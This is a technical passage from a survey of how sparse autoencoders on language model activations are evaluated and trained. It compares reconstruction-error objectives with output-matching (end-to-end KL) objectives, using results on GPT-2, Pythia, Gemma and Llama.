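An SAE with a small average loss may still lose information that a particular task requires. Makelov and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had worked out in 2022 which attention heads perform this task. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

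Makelov and colleagues substituted reconstructions at whole groups of these heads. Their measure was the logit difference $d$, the log probability of the indirect object minus that of the repeated name. It averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model, which makes "Mary" about 27 times as likely as "John". The sufficiency score is the share that remains after substitution:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{SAE}}]}{\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{orig}}]} .$$

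For necessity they kept the average activation plus the SAE's error, as described earlier, and compared the result with the average activation alone. Writing $d_{\text{err}}$ and $d_{\text{mean}}$ for the average logit differences in those two runs, the score is

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|d_{\text{err}} - d_{\text{mean}}|}{|d_{\text{orig}} - d_{\text{mean}}|} .$$

If the average alone gave 0.3 and adding the error raised this to 0.9, the necessity score would be $1 - 0.6/3.0 = 0.8$. The 0.2 shortfall represents task information that the features did not capture.

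Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary by hand to find out what a good one could achieve. Its feature for "the indirect object is John", for example, is the average activation on such prompts minus the average on all prompts. Reconstructions from this dictionary were both sufficient and necessary. Standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task also did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. The researchers suspect the task prompts were much better suited as training data. If so, sufficiency on general text is weak evidence of sufficiency on a narrow task, even a simple one.

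The scores also have limits. Because $d$ compares only two names, it would stay the same if both lost probability to some third word. Makelov and colleagues point out that the test evaluates the dictionary as a whole, not how well it separates one concept from another.

### Error nodes

Instead of discarding the SAE's error, researchers can leave it in the model and measure how much of the computation depends on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

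$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

and treat the error $\epsilon(x)$ as a node in the model's computation, next to the features. With all the nodes in place, the model behaves exactly as it did before. Removing the error nodes then shows what the features can do alone.

They applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, two open models, with SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. After "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers estimated each node's effect on this preference, kept the nodes above a threshold as a circuit $C$, and set all other nodes to their average values. If $m$ is the average preference for the right verb, the circuit's faithfulness is

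$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average.

About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia and about 500 in Gemma, but these counts include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector and can hold far more information than a feature. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance fell severely, and adding more features to the circuit could not restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with another method of finding circuits. The pattern makes sense because an MLP's error affects one addition to the stream, whereas an error in the stream affects everything that passes through that point.

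An error node can have a large effect even when little separate information is missing. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a follow-up study on Gemma-2-2B, removed the residual stream's error nodes at the last token in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13 but recovered completely when the researchers restored the original values of the top three features in layers 16 to 21. In this task, the errors mattered largely because a few later features depended on them.

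### A certificate for the substituted run

All of these measures come from a finite sample of text, and the true average could be worse. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that allows for this. They call the bound a certificate. It is an upper limit on the original model's average loss $R(M)$ that goes by way of the SAE, and it holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

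$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h_G) + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + S .$$

The loss is cross-entropy in bits (one nat, the natural-log unit, is about 1.44 bits), averaged over a sequence of 32 tokens. A bound of this kind requires the loss to have a maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's probabilities in equal parts with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This limits the loss to a range of width $\Delta$, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

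The *proxy risk* $\hat{R}(h_G)$ is the loss of a substituted run that may use only the features in a pool $G$. The pool contains every feature that activated when the SAE was run on separate calibration text. The *reconstruction loss gap* $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original run and a substituted run that may use any feature. Because the difference is absolute, a decrease in loss on one sequence can't cancel an increase on another, as it can in the ordinary cross-entropy increase.

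*Support mismatch* $\hat{\eta}$ is the fraction of new inputs for which the SAE wants a feature outside the pool. On those inputs the restricted and unrestricted runs may differ, in the worst case by the full range, so the bound multiplies the fraction by $\Delta$. The last term, $S$, allows for sampling error in the three measured quantities. With $N$ test sequences it is

$$S = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\Big(2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)} + \sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}\Big).$$

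It shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many sequences.

For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, 10,000 sequences and $\delta = 0.05$, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Proxy risk | 6.21 |
| Reconstruction loss gap | 0.92 |
| Support mismatch, 0.29% of inputs | 0.05 |
| Sampling term | 0.75 |
| Certificate | 7.92 |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate *non-vacuous* if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. At the same sample size, the certificate is 8.28 bits for GPT-2 Small with an SAE at layer 6, against 15.62 for a uniform guess, and 7.72 bits for Gemma-2B at layer 12, against 17.97. All three models also pass a stricter version that holds for every possible pool of the same size. This requires 2,000 sequences for GPT-2 Small, about 3,000 for Gemma-2B and about 5,000 for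 Llama-3-8B.

The result for Llama depends heavily on the layer. In the next table, the fourth column shows what the bound would be with unlimited test data, and the last column shows how often the two runs agree on the most likely next token. The original model's loss is 5.29 bits.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Proxy risk | Loss gap | Bound with unlimited data | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
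| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 47% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 50% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

Layers 4 to 16 can never pass, however much text the researchers test, partly because errors introduced early grow as they move through the network. For layers 4 and 8, the gap between the two runs widened sharply within one or two layers, while for layer 24 and later it hardly widened. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the certificates were nearly the same from layer 0 to layer 10. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report only one layer for Gemma-2B.

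The early Llama results may also understate the quality of those SAEs. For consistency, the researchers kept 64 active features per token for every model, but the Llama SAEs had been trained with 192. The number of features kept has a large effect. At layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 774,000 sequences to pass with 16 active features and about 1,000 with 128.

A non-vacuous certificate is a weak result. Layer 20 passes, yet its substituted run picks a different top token from the original model almost two times out of three. It scores 44% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, compared with 63% for the original model and 25% for guessing. The bound also limits the original model's loss, but testing that model directly gives a tighter limit for Llama, 5.50 bits instead of 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept this and present the certificate as a check on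 whether the SAE keeps enough predictive information to support any bound at all. They do not claim that the features are interpretable or that the model uses them.

For functional sufficiency, the loss gap is more useful than the total. Including its share of $S$, it is about 1.18 bits at layer 30, which is a tolerance as defined earlier. The total can change while the SAE stays the same. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal cut the calibration text from 2.24 million tokens to 0.28 million, support mismatch rose from 0.3% to 25% and the certificate rose from 7.92 to 12.05 bits, but the proxy risk and loss gap barely changed.

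The guarantee covers only text like the test sample. When the pool was drawn from ordinary English, the certificates remained non-vacuous after random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but all became vacuous on sequences of purely random tokens.

### Rare failures

A bound on an average doesn't limit the worst case, and even a larger sample may not reveal it. If an SAE fails on one token in 100,000, a test on 10,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing every failure. A longer test would include some failures, but they would barely change the average.

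Splitting the average by type of input helps when researchers know which types to check. *Breaking the Block* (2025) reports KL divergence on special tokens, such as the markers that structure a chat, separately from the overall figure.

Plotting individual scores can reveal unexpected failures. In the follow-up study on Gemma-2-2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, calculated by averaging the scores for each prompt. Some of these scores were far outside the normal range of 0 to 1 when the full model had little preference between the two verbs. For example, if the full model scores 0.2, the empty circuit 0.1 and the tested circuit 0.9, faithfulness is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. A few such prompts can dominate the mean.

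When the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident (16,433 out of 50,538), the mean fell to 0.526. This mean still described few prompts well, because the circuit worked on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. Marks and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio of averages, which avoids the extreme scores but would also hide this split. Makelov and colleagues checked for this kind of problem and found that logit differences on their task stayed close to the mean.

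### Several layers at once

Most published scores come from replacing activations with SAE reconstructions one layer at a time. Explaining a whole computation requires features at many layers, and good scores at each layer don't guarantee a good result when the reconstructions are used together. The first SAE changes the input to the second, which may never have been trained on activations like these and adds its own error.

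*ReSAE* (2026) separates these effects by replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B in two ways. In the first, each SAE encodes the activation saved from the unmodified run. In the second, which is harder, each SAE encodes the activation that results from the earlier substitutions. With saved activations, the paper's own SAEs raised cross-entropy from 2.260 to 2.398 with 320 active features. For ordinary SAEs, the joint damage was far from the sum of the damage at each layer, especially when few features were active, so adding up single-layer scores cannot replace the joint test.

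In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLPs' outputs from the residual stream. They left the attention layers in place. The modified model's top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

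Small errors in each layer could produce such a result. As a crude estimate, if each of the model's 17 MLP replacements independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it $0.96^{17}$, or 50%, of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and Ameisen and colleagues note that they can compound across layers.

To study a single prompt, researchers can add the autoencoder's reconstruction errors back and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but they would match however poor the features were, so the match is not evidence of sufficiency.

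## The view that the representation itself should be preserved

One view is that an SAE's loss should preserve the activation itself. A researcher who takes this view trains the SAE to minimize reconstruction error at a chosen sparsity, and runs the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation only as a check afterwards. The L1 and TopK losses already work this way, and there are good reasons to keep them.

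### The case for reconstruction

Many components use the same activation, since every attention head and MLP in the later layers reads from the residual stream. A loss tied to one component preserves only what that component uses, and a loss tied to the final prediction preserves only what affected predictions on the training text. An exact reconstruction preserves what every component uses, and by the Lipschitz bound given earlier, an approximate one limits each component's error in proportion to that component's sensitivity. The same is true of anything else that uses the activation, even if nobody considered it during training, such as a *probe* (a small classifier fitted to activations) that another researcher trains later.

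Reconstruction training also cannot exploit peculiarities of the later layers, because it doesn't use them. An output loss rewards any vector from which the frozen layers produce the right probabilities, including vectors that no real text would produce. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports a possible sign of this in end-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues had trained to match the output of GPT-2 Small. Lee and Heimersheim moved layer 6 activations increasingly far in the direction of the SAE's error and measured the resulting KL divergence. With ordinary SAEs, the divergence rose much as it did in random directions with realistic statistics, but with end-to-end SAEs it stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then climbed steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

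An output loss penalizes only divergence in the model's output, so a reconstruction that is far from the original activation but produces low divergence is not defective in itself. However, an end-to-end SAE then relies on the later layers being insensitive to certain large errors, and those errors may affect a new probe or the model's output on a different kind of text.

Training on reconstruction also takes less compute. A researcher can run the language model once, store the activations, shuffle them so that each batch mixes tokens from many texts, and train any number of SAEs on the same data. Training on an output loss requires running the later layers, and the tokens of each text have to stay in order because later attention heads combine them.

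Deshpande timed reconstruction training for an SAE with 16,384 features on stored activations from GPT-2 Small. Training processed about 315,000 activations per second, so a run of 100 million tokens would take just over five minutes once the activations exist. The time saved matters most when researchers compare many widths and sparsity levels. The SAEs in *ReSAE*, for instance, cover several layers of a model but use activations collected in a single pass.

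### How well reconstruction error predicts output error

These advantages would count for little if a lower MSE didn't also bring the output closer to the original. Gao and colleagues found that it does, at least within one kind of SAE. When they held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, the KL divergence followed a power law in the MSE:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx c \cdot \mathrm{MSE}^{\,p},$$

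with constants $c$ and $p$ that depend on the setting. The increase in cross-entropy followed a power law too. With $p = 1$, for example, halving the MSE would halve the KL divergence from any starting point.

One reason to expect such a relation is that, for small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length. If a larger SAE's errors are shorter than a smaller one's but have the same mix of directions, the divergence should shrink in proportion to the MSE. In a related result, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the size of a large SAE's error on a token in Gemma 2 9B was largely predictable from a small SAE's error on the same token, so the larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same text as the smaller ones.

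The relation no longer holds when something other than size changes. Gao and colleagues compared activation functions in SAEs with 128 active features on GPT-2 Small, and at the same MSE, TopK gave a lower downstream loss than the others. They found the same on GPT-4, though they were less confident in those runs. They also varied the number of active features after training. With a few more than it had in training, a TopK SAE reconstructs slightly better, but with many more its MSE becomes much worse. The downstream loss worsens less than the MSE, so the errors that the extra features add must raise the downstream loss less than usual errors of the same size.

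*ReSAE* gives an example in which the two measures rank SAEs in opposite orders. Its method predicts each selected layer's activation from the previous selected layer with a linear map plus a constant, and trains the SAE only on what the map can't predict. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs recovered 78% to 86% of the activations' variance, depending on sparsity, while ordinary SAEs recovered 82% to 90%. Yet the *ReSAE* versions gave lower cross-entropy at every sparsity level when reconstructions of the saved activations were substituted at all four selected layers. In the harder joint test described earlier, ordinary SAEs did better at the lowest numbers of active features, and the *ReSAE* versions did better with 160 or 320 active features.

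The comparison isn't quite at equal sparsity, because a later layer's reconstruction in *ReSAE* builds on the earlier layers' reconstructions and so uses their active features as well as its own. But extra features would normally raise the recovered variance too, and here it was lower. MSE is therefore a fair guide for a developer scaling up one recipe, but it is unreliable for choosing between recipes.

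Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence that an SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known features. Three of them recovered about 67% of the variance, which would usually be considered reasonable, but almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features per batch instead of per token, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. A plain TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, but only 43% when some features were more common than others.

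### Errors that do more damage than noise

The best-known objection to reconstruction as a target dates from March 2024. Wes Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, asked whether an SAE's errors change the model's output more than other errors of the same size. Suppose the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ lies at a distance $\varepsilon$ from the activation $x$. Gurnee drew a random vector $x_\varepsilon$ at the same distance,

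$$\lVert x - x_\varepsilon \rVert = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert = \varepsilon,$$

with every direction equally likely, and ran GPT-2 Small once with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and once with $x_\varepsilon$. The test covered two million tokens and SAEs with 32 features for each dimension of the residual stream. At every layer, the SAE's reconstructions did more damage than the random vectors. Their KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, and they increased cross-entropy two to four times as much.

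Gurnee tested two simple explanations, and neither was sufficient. The first was that SAEs with an L1 penalty return vectors that are too short. But shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, barely affected the output. The second was that SAE errors at different tokens add up, while random errors average out. Making the substitution at only one token reduced all the effects, but the SAE's KL divergence was still more than twice that of the random vector.

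The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the gap. Individual tokens still varied a great deal. When Gurnee compared reconstructions with 500 random vectors for the same token, some raised the KL divergence no more than a typical random vector, and many raised it far more. Rare tokens were not worse than common ones. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7, perhaps because replacing one layer's contribution changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream.

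Gurnee concluded that the errors were systematic, and that reducing the MSE further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model. He suggested several possible causes. The L1 penalty may discourage SAEs from representing properties that need many active features at once, such as a token's position, which takes up about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Other properties may not correspond to directions at all. The SAEs may have had too little training, or GPT-2 may be unusual. The random vectors may have been a poor baseline.

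A reader of the post proposed an explanation more favourable to SAEs. Suppose that later layers read the activation along particular directions and ignore small values as noise. A random error of size $\varepsilon$ in 768 dimensions typically has a component of only $\varepsilon/\sqrt{768}$, or about $0.04\varepsilon$, along any one direction, so the layers would ignore most of it. An SAE's error is concentrated in a few feature directions and could exceed the noise threshold there. If so, a high KL divergence would suggest that the SAE had found the directions the model uses. Gurnee replied that the errors should then be far worse than random on nearly every token, and on many tokens they weren't.

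### A fairer baseline

The doubt about the random vectors turned out to be the most important. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the later layers may ignore directions in which activations rarely vary. Gurnee gives the example of a space with 1,000 dimensions in which most activations occupy only 500. About half of a random error's squared length lies in the unused dimensions. If KL divergence is proportional to the squared length in the used dimensions, an error of the same length confined to those dimensions produces twice the KL divergence, which would nearly account for the smallest ratio Gurnee measured.

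Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with random errors that resemble differences between real activations. In one version, they drew two vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the real activations, took the difference, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. In another, they used the difference between two real activations from unrelated text. An earlier baseline had moved the activation towards a random point, which partly removes the original activation, and that removal alone does a lot of damage. They avoided this by leaving the original activation out of the difference.

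Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap Gurnee found between SAE errors and random errors that could point in any direction, but most of it disappeared when they compared SAE errors with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they could not explain why.

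So an ordinary SAE's error is about as harmful as a typical error among the directions in which activations vary. This is expected because the loss doesn't depend on the later layers, so it doesn't push the error towards or away from harmful directions. The word "pathological" was too strong, but the objection is still partly right. Gurnee's random vectors did between a fifth and a half as much damage as the SAE at the same distance, so the output could be much better at the same MSE. An SAE may not be able to exploit this, because those vectors spread their error over all 768 dimensions, and a few active features can't produce an arbitrary vector of that kind.

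Distance may also be the wrong measure of which errors the later layers tolerate. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, regions where small changes hardly affect the output. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. These resembled real activations more closely than simple random combinations of features did, but lacked the plateaus. A reconstruction could therefore be close to the original and have plausible features, yet lie where the model is less tolerant of further error.

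### Two kinds of error with similar costs

Engels and colleagues tested whether some parts of the error do more harm than others. They fitted the best linear map from the activation $x$ to the SAE's error, and called the map's output the *linear error* and the remainder the *nonlinear error*. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the SAE at the same sparsity reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. They infer that the features the SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the linear error.

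They then replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy loss this removed. Each part reduced the loss about as much as its size would predict, with the linear part possibly reducing it slightly more. Since the two kinds of error seem to have different causes, this is good evidence that MSE is a reasonable proxy on average. Individual directions could still differ greatly in their effect, because each part contains many of them.

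The constant nonlinear part also suggests that widening an SAE will never make its reconstruction exact, which is the case where the reconstruction view is strongest. Gao and colleagues' scaling formula for GPT-4 similarly implies that an SAE with 32 active features leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained, however large its dictionary. Training an SAE on only one kind of text helps somewhat. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and that a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear.

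### Error depends on the choice of units

Since some error always remains, it matters how the loss weighs one error against another. MSE gives equal weight to equal distances, but distance depends on the scale of the coordinates. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) examines this at the end of a network, where a matrix turns activations into logits. In one example, the matrix multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. Relative to the second direction, an error in the first then counts 10,000 times as much for an SAE trained on the result as for one trained on the original activations. The original and scaled activations contain the same information, but SAEs can learn different features from them.

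Even researchers who train on reconstruction alone consider later layers when choosing which activations to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues took most of their activations from the residual stream after layer normalization, which rescales them, because the model's components use them in that form. They also scaled every activation to the same length so that long ones would not dominate the loss.

### Preserving linear readouts

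Deshpande proposes a loss that depends less on the size of each direction. His decoder-preserving SAE keeps the MSE but adds a penalty when a newly fitted linear predictor would make different predictions from the reconstructions than from the original activations. "Decoder" refers to this predictor, not to the SAE's own decoder.

Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be $n$ activations, and let $y$ list a value to predict for each one, such as 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not. Ridge regression chooses weights $w$ that minimize

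$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert Xw - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the second term keeps the weights small. The resulting predictions are $K_X y$, with

$$K_X = X\big(X^\top X + n\lambda I\big)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$ is the *ridge prediction operator*. It turns any list of targets into the best ridge predictions from $X$. Fitting new predictors to the reconstructions $\hat{X}$ gives a second operator, $K_{\hat{X}}$. The distortion for a target $y$ is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, and the sum over a complete set of perpendicular targets of length one measures distortion overall:

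$$d(y) = \lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\, y \rVert_2^2, \qquad D^2 = \lVert K_X - K_{\hat{X}} \rVert_F^2 .$$

The subscript $F$ means that one squares all the entries of the matrix and adds them up before taking the root.

Deshpande proves with a two-activation example that SAEs with equal MSE and equal L0 can preserve different readouts. The activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(1.5,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$, and another as $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1.5)$. Each SAE uses one feature per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. Suppose the target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and readouts are fitted with a ridge penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$. A readout fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first activation. A readout fitted to the first SAE's output predicts 0.69, while one fitted to the second SAE's output predicts 0.5. If the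 target is reversed, the prediction for the second activation is 0.5 with the original activations or the first SAE's output, and 0.69 with the second SAE's output.

Unlike MSE, the new penalty also limits how much omitting a single direction can add to the loss. Omitting an independent direction with variance $v$ adds $v$ to the MSE, but it adds $\big(v/(v+\lambda)\big)^2$ to the average readout distortion, which never exceeds 1. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, the added distortions are 0.90 and 0.44, so omitting the direction with nine times the variance adds only about twice as much.

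Still, a one-feature SAE trained on this penalty would keep the larger direction, even though the next layer in that example depended almost entirely on the smaller one. Deshpande proves more generally that if the only limit on a reconstruction is how many independent directions it may use, and all readouts count equally, the best choice is the directions with the most variance, as under MSE. A sparse code doesn't fit that assumption exactly, so an SAE may behave differently.

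Giving some readouts more weight can change the order. In the example, the smaller direction ranks above the larger once its readouts have slightly more than twice the weight of the larger direction's. In a synthetic test, giving more weight to readouts that depended on weak features reduced their distortion by about a quarter compared with MSE training, with no measurable loss in reconstruction.

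### Why the loss still needs MSE

Readout distortion can't replace MSE because it ignores rotations. The operator $K_X$ depends on the activations only through their dot products with one another, so the distortion is zero exactly when $XX^\top = \hat{X}\hat{X}^\top$. A rotated copy meets this condition, as in the earlier 90-degree example, so Deshpande's loss keeps MSE to hold the reconstruction in the model's own coordinates:

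$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} + \gamma\,\hat{R} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

Here $\hat{R}$ estimates the distortion from random targets, relative to the size of the original predictions. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms, and the last term enforces sparsity.

In the other direction, low reconstruction error does guarantee low distortion. Deshpande shows that

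$$\lVert K_X - K_{\hat{X}} \rVert_F \le \frac{\lVert X \rVert + \lVert \hat{X} \rVert}{n\lambda}\,\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert_F ,$$

where $\lVert X \rVert$ is the most that $X$ can stretch a vector of length one. This supports the claim that good reconstruction serves even readers that don't exist yet. If the MSE could reach zero, the extra penalty would be unnecessary.

### Results on GPT-2

Deshpande tested the loss on the residual stream after block 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. In preliminary runs, he looked for the smallest $\gamma$ that reduced distortion by at least 10% while keeping the MSE within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. He then fixed this value and trained three new pairs of SAEs on 100 million tokens each. The two SAEs in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order.

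On new text, the decoder-preserving SAEs had 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% less distortion than their partners. They also had slightly lower reconstruction error and slightly fewer active features. Each training step on stored activations took 21% longer. A larger $\gamma$ reduced distortion by 24% but raised reconstruction error by about 7%.

The improvement did not extend to every readout. The new SAE did clearly better than the ordinary one on 67% to 69% of the random targets that Deshpande tried and clearly worse on 9% to 10%, with little difference on the rest. These results come from one layer of one small model. Distortion fell by similar amounts in single runs at another GPT-2 layer and on Pythia, but those runs lacked the full set of controls.

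Deshpande then put the reconstructions back into the frozen model, though the new penalty was not designed to improve the results of doing so. He first ran a *noninferiority test*, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Here, the KL divergence could be at most 1% higher than with the ordinary SAE. All three pairs passed on 2,048 passages of web text, with KL divergences 1.0%, 2.6% and 2.2% lower.

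The indirect-object task, where the model should continue a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", gave the opposite result. The original model was right on 99.7% of prompts. In all three pairs, the decoder-preserving SAE made the model less accurate than the ordinary SAE did, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. It also caused a larger error in the logit difference between the two names.

### Information that the model may be unable to use

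Lower distortion helps a refitted readout, but the attention heads that copy Mary's name are frozen and depend on the name appearing in particular directions at about the right strength. This may be why an 11% reduction in distortion produced a much smaller change in KL divergence. Whether a refitted readout improves also depends on the test. Probes limited to a few of the SAE's features showed no improvement on Pythia.

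The new SAE may perform worse on names because it has lost information about which name is the indirect object. Distortion can rise for particular readouts even when it falls on average. Alternatively, the SAE may have kept the information in a form that the frozen heads can't use. Training a new predictor of the indirect object on each SAE's reconstructions would help to decide between these explanations. If the predictor did worse on the new SAE's reconstructions, the information would have become harder to recover even with new weights. If it did equally well on both, the information would still be there, but in a form that the frozen heads can't use as well.

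## The view that the model's output should be matched

When the frozen attention heads can't use the information in a reconstruction, the model's predictions get worse. A loss that compares predictions penalizes the SAE for this, even if a refitted readout could recover the information. Braun and colleagues proposed training SAEs on such a loss in 2024. They argued that squared error is the wrong goal because a feature's effect on it may be only weakly related to the feature's effect on the model's behaviour.

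Braun and colleagues accept that the choice of loss wouldn't matter if activations were built from a small, finite set of true features, since an ordinary SAE would then find them. In practice, SAEs show *feature splitting*, in which a larger and sparser dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones, as Bricken and colleagues observed. Splitting has no natural end, so an SAE trained on squared error can keep using up features on distinctions in the text that hardly affect the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues suggest this may be why Marks and colleagues found that so much of the model's performance depended on the error nodes.

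### Codebook features

An earlier method also trained sparse codes on a model's predictions, but it changed the model as well. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, compared each activation with a large set of code vectors, picked the $k$ vectors closest to it in direction, and replaced the activation with their sum. A code is either on or off, whereas an SAE's features have graded values. Tamkin and colleagues put a separate codebook on every attention head, every MLP, or both, and then fine-tuned the whole network with the loss

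$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} .$$

The first term is the usual next-token cross-entropy. The second keeps the code vectors close to the activations they replace, because without it the vectors tended to grow and make training unstable.

Adding codebooks moderately increased the loss of a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters. With eight active codes per attention head, its cross-entropy on Wikipedia text was 2.74, compared with 2.41 for the same model fine-tuned without codebooks. A model with 160 million parameters, also fine-tuned without codebooks, scored 2.72, so adding codebooks increased the loss about as much as switching to a model with 60% fewer parameters.

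In a second experiment, small transformers learned to predict sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states that allows only some moves between states. The original model made allowed moves 97% of the time. With one active code in each attention and MLP codebook, that share fell to 64%, although cross-entropy rose only from 1.18 to 1.27. With 128 active codes, the model nearly matched the original on both measures.

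Codebook features are sufficient only for the fine-tuned network, whose layers have adapted to them. They don't show what the original layers could compute from the same codes. Tamkin and colleagues froze the model in preliminary tests, and performance was much worse. But they trained those codebooks on reconstruction alone, so the tests don't show whether a prediction loss could work with a frozen model.

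### One training step

Braun and colleagues train a single SAE inside a frozen model. In each step, they first run the unmodified model on a batch of text and save its next-token probabilities $y$. The SAE encodes and decodes the activation $a$ at every token position in the chosen layer. They then run the later layers on the reconstructions, which gives new probabilities $\hat{y}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(a) \rVert_1 ,$$

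where $\mathrm{Enc}(a)$ is the code and $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. No term compares the reconstruction with the activation. Backpropagation works back from the probabilities through the later layers to find how the loss depends on each number in the reconstruction, and from there on each weight in the SAE. The optimizer then updates the SAE's weights and leaves the model's weights alone.

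The earlier example with tokens A and B shows how this differs from training on squared error. The gap between the logits is five times the second number of the activation $(3,\ 0.4)$, and the reconstruction $(3,\ 0)$ lowers A's probability from 0.88 to 0.5. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the gap is the new probability minus the original one, or −0.38. With respect to the reconstruction it is five times as large in the second number and zero in the first:

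| Reconstruction | Gradient of squared error | Gradient of KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ -0.8)$ | $(0,\ -1.9)$ |
| $(2.6,\ 0.4)$ | $(-0.8,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0)$ |

Squared error pushes equally hard against both errors. KL divergence pushes only against the error that changes the prediction.

This signal reaches only active features. The feature for the second number is inactive in the code that produces $(3,\ 0)$, so the update from this token can't activate it. Instead, the update tilts the active feature's decoder direction towards the second number. That helps on this token but changes the reconstruction of every other token on which the feature is active.

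Gradients also pass between token positions. If an attention head at position 20 copies a name from position 5, a wrong prediction at position 20 changes how the SAE encodes the name at position 5. Squared error at position 5 is the same whether or not later predictions depend on the name.

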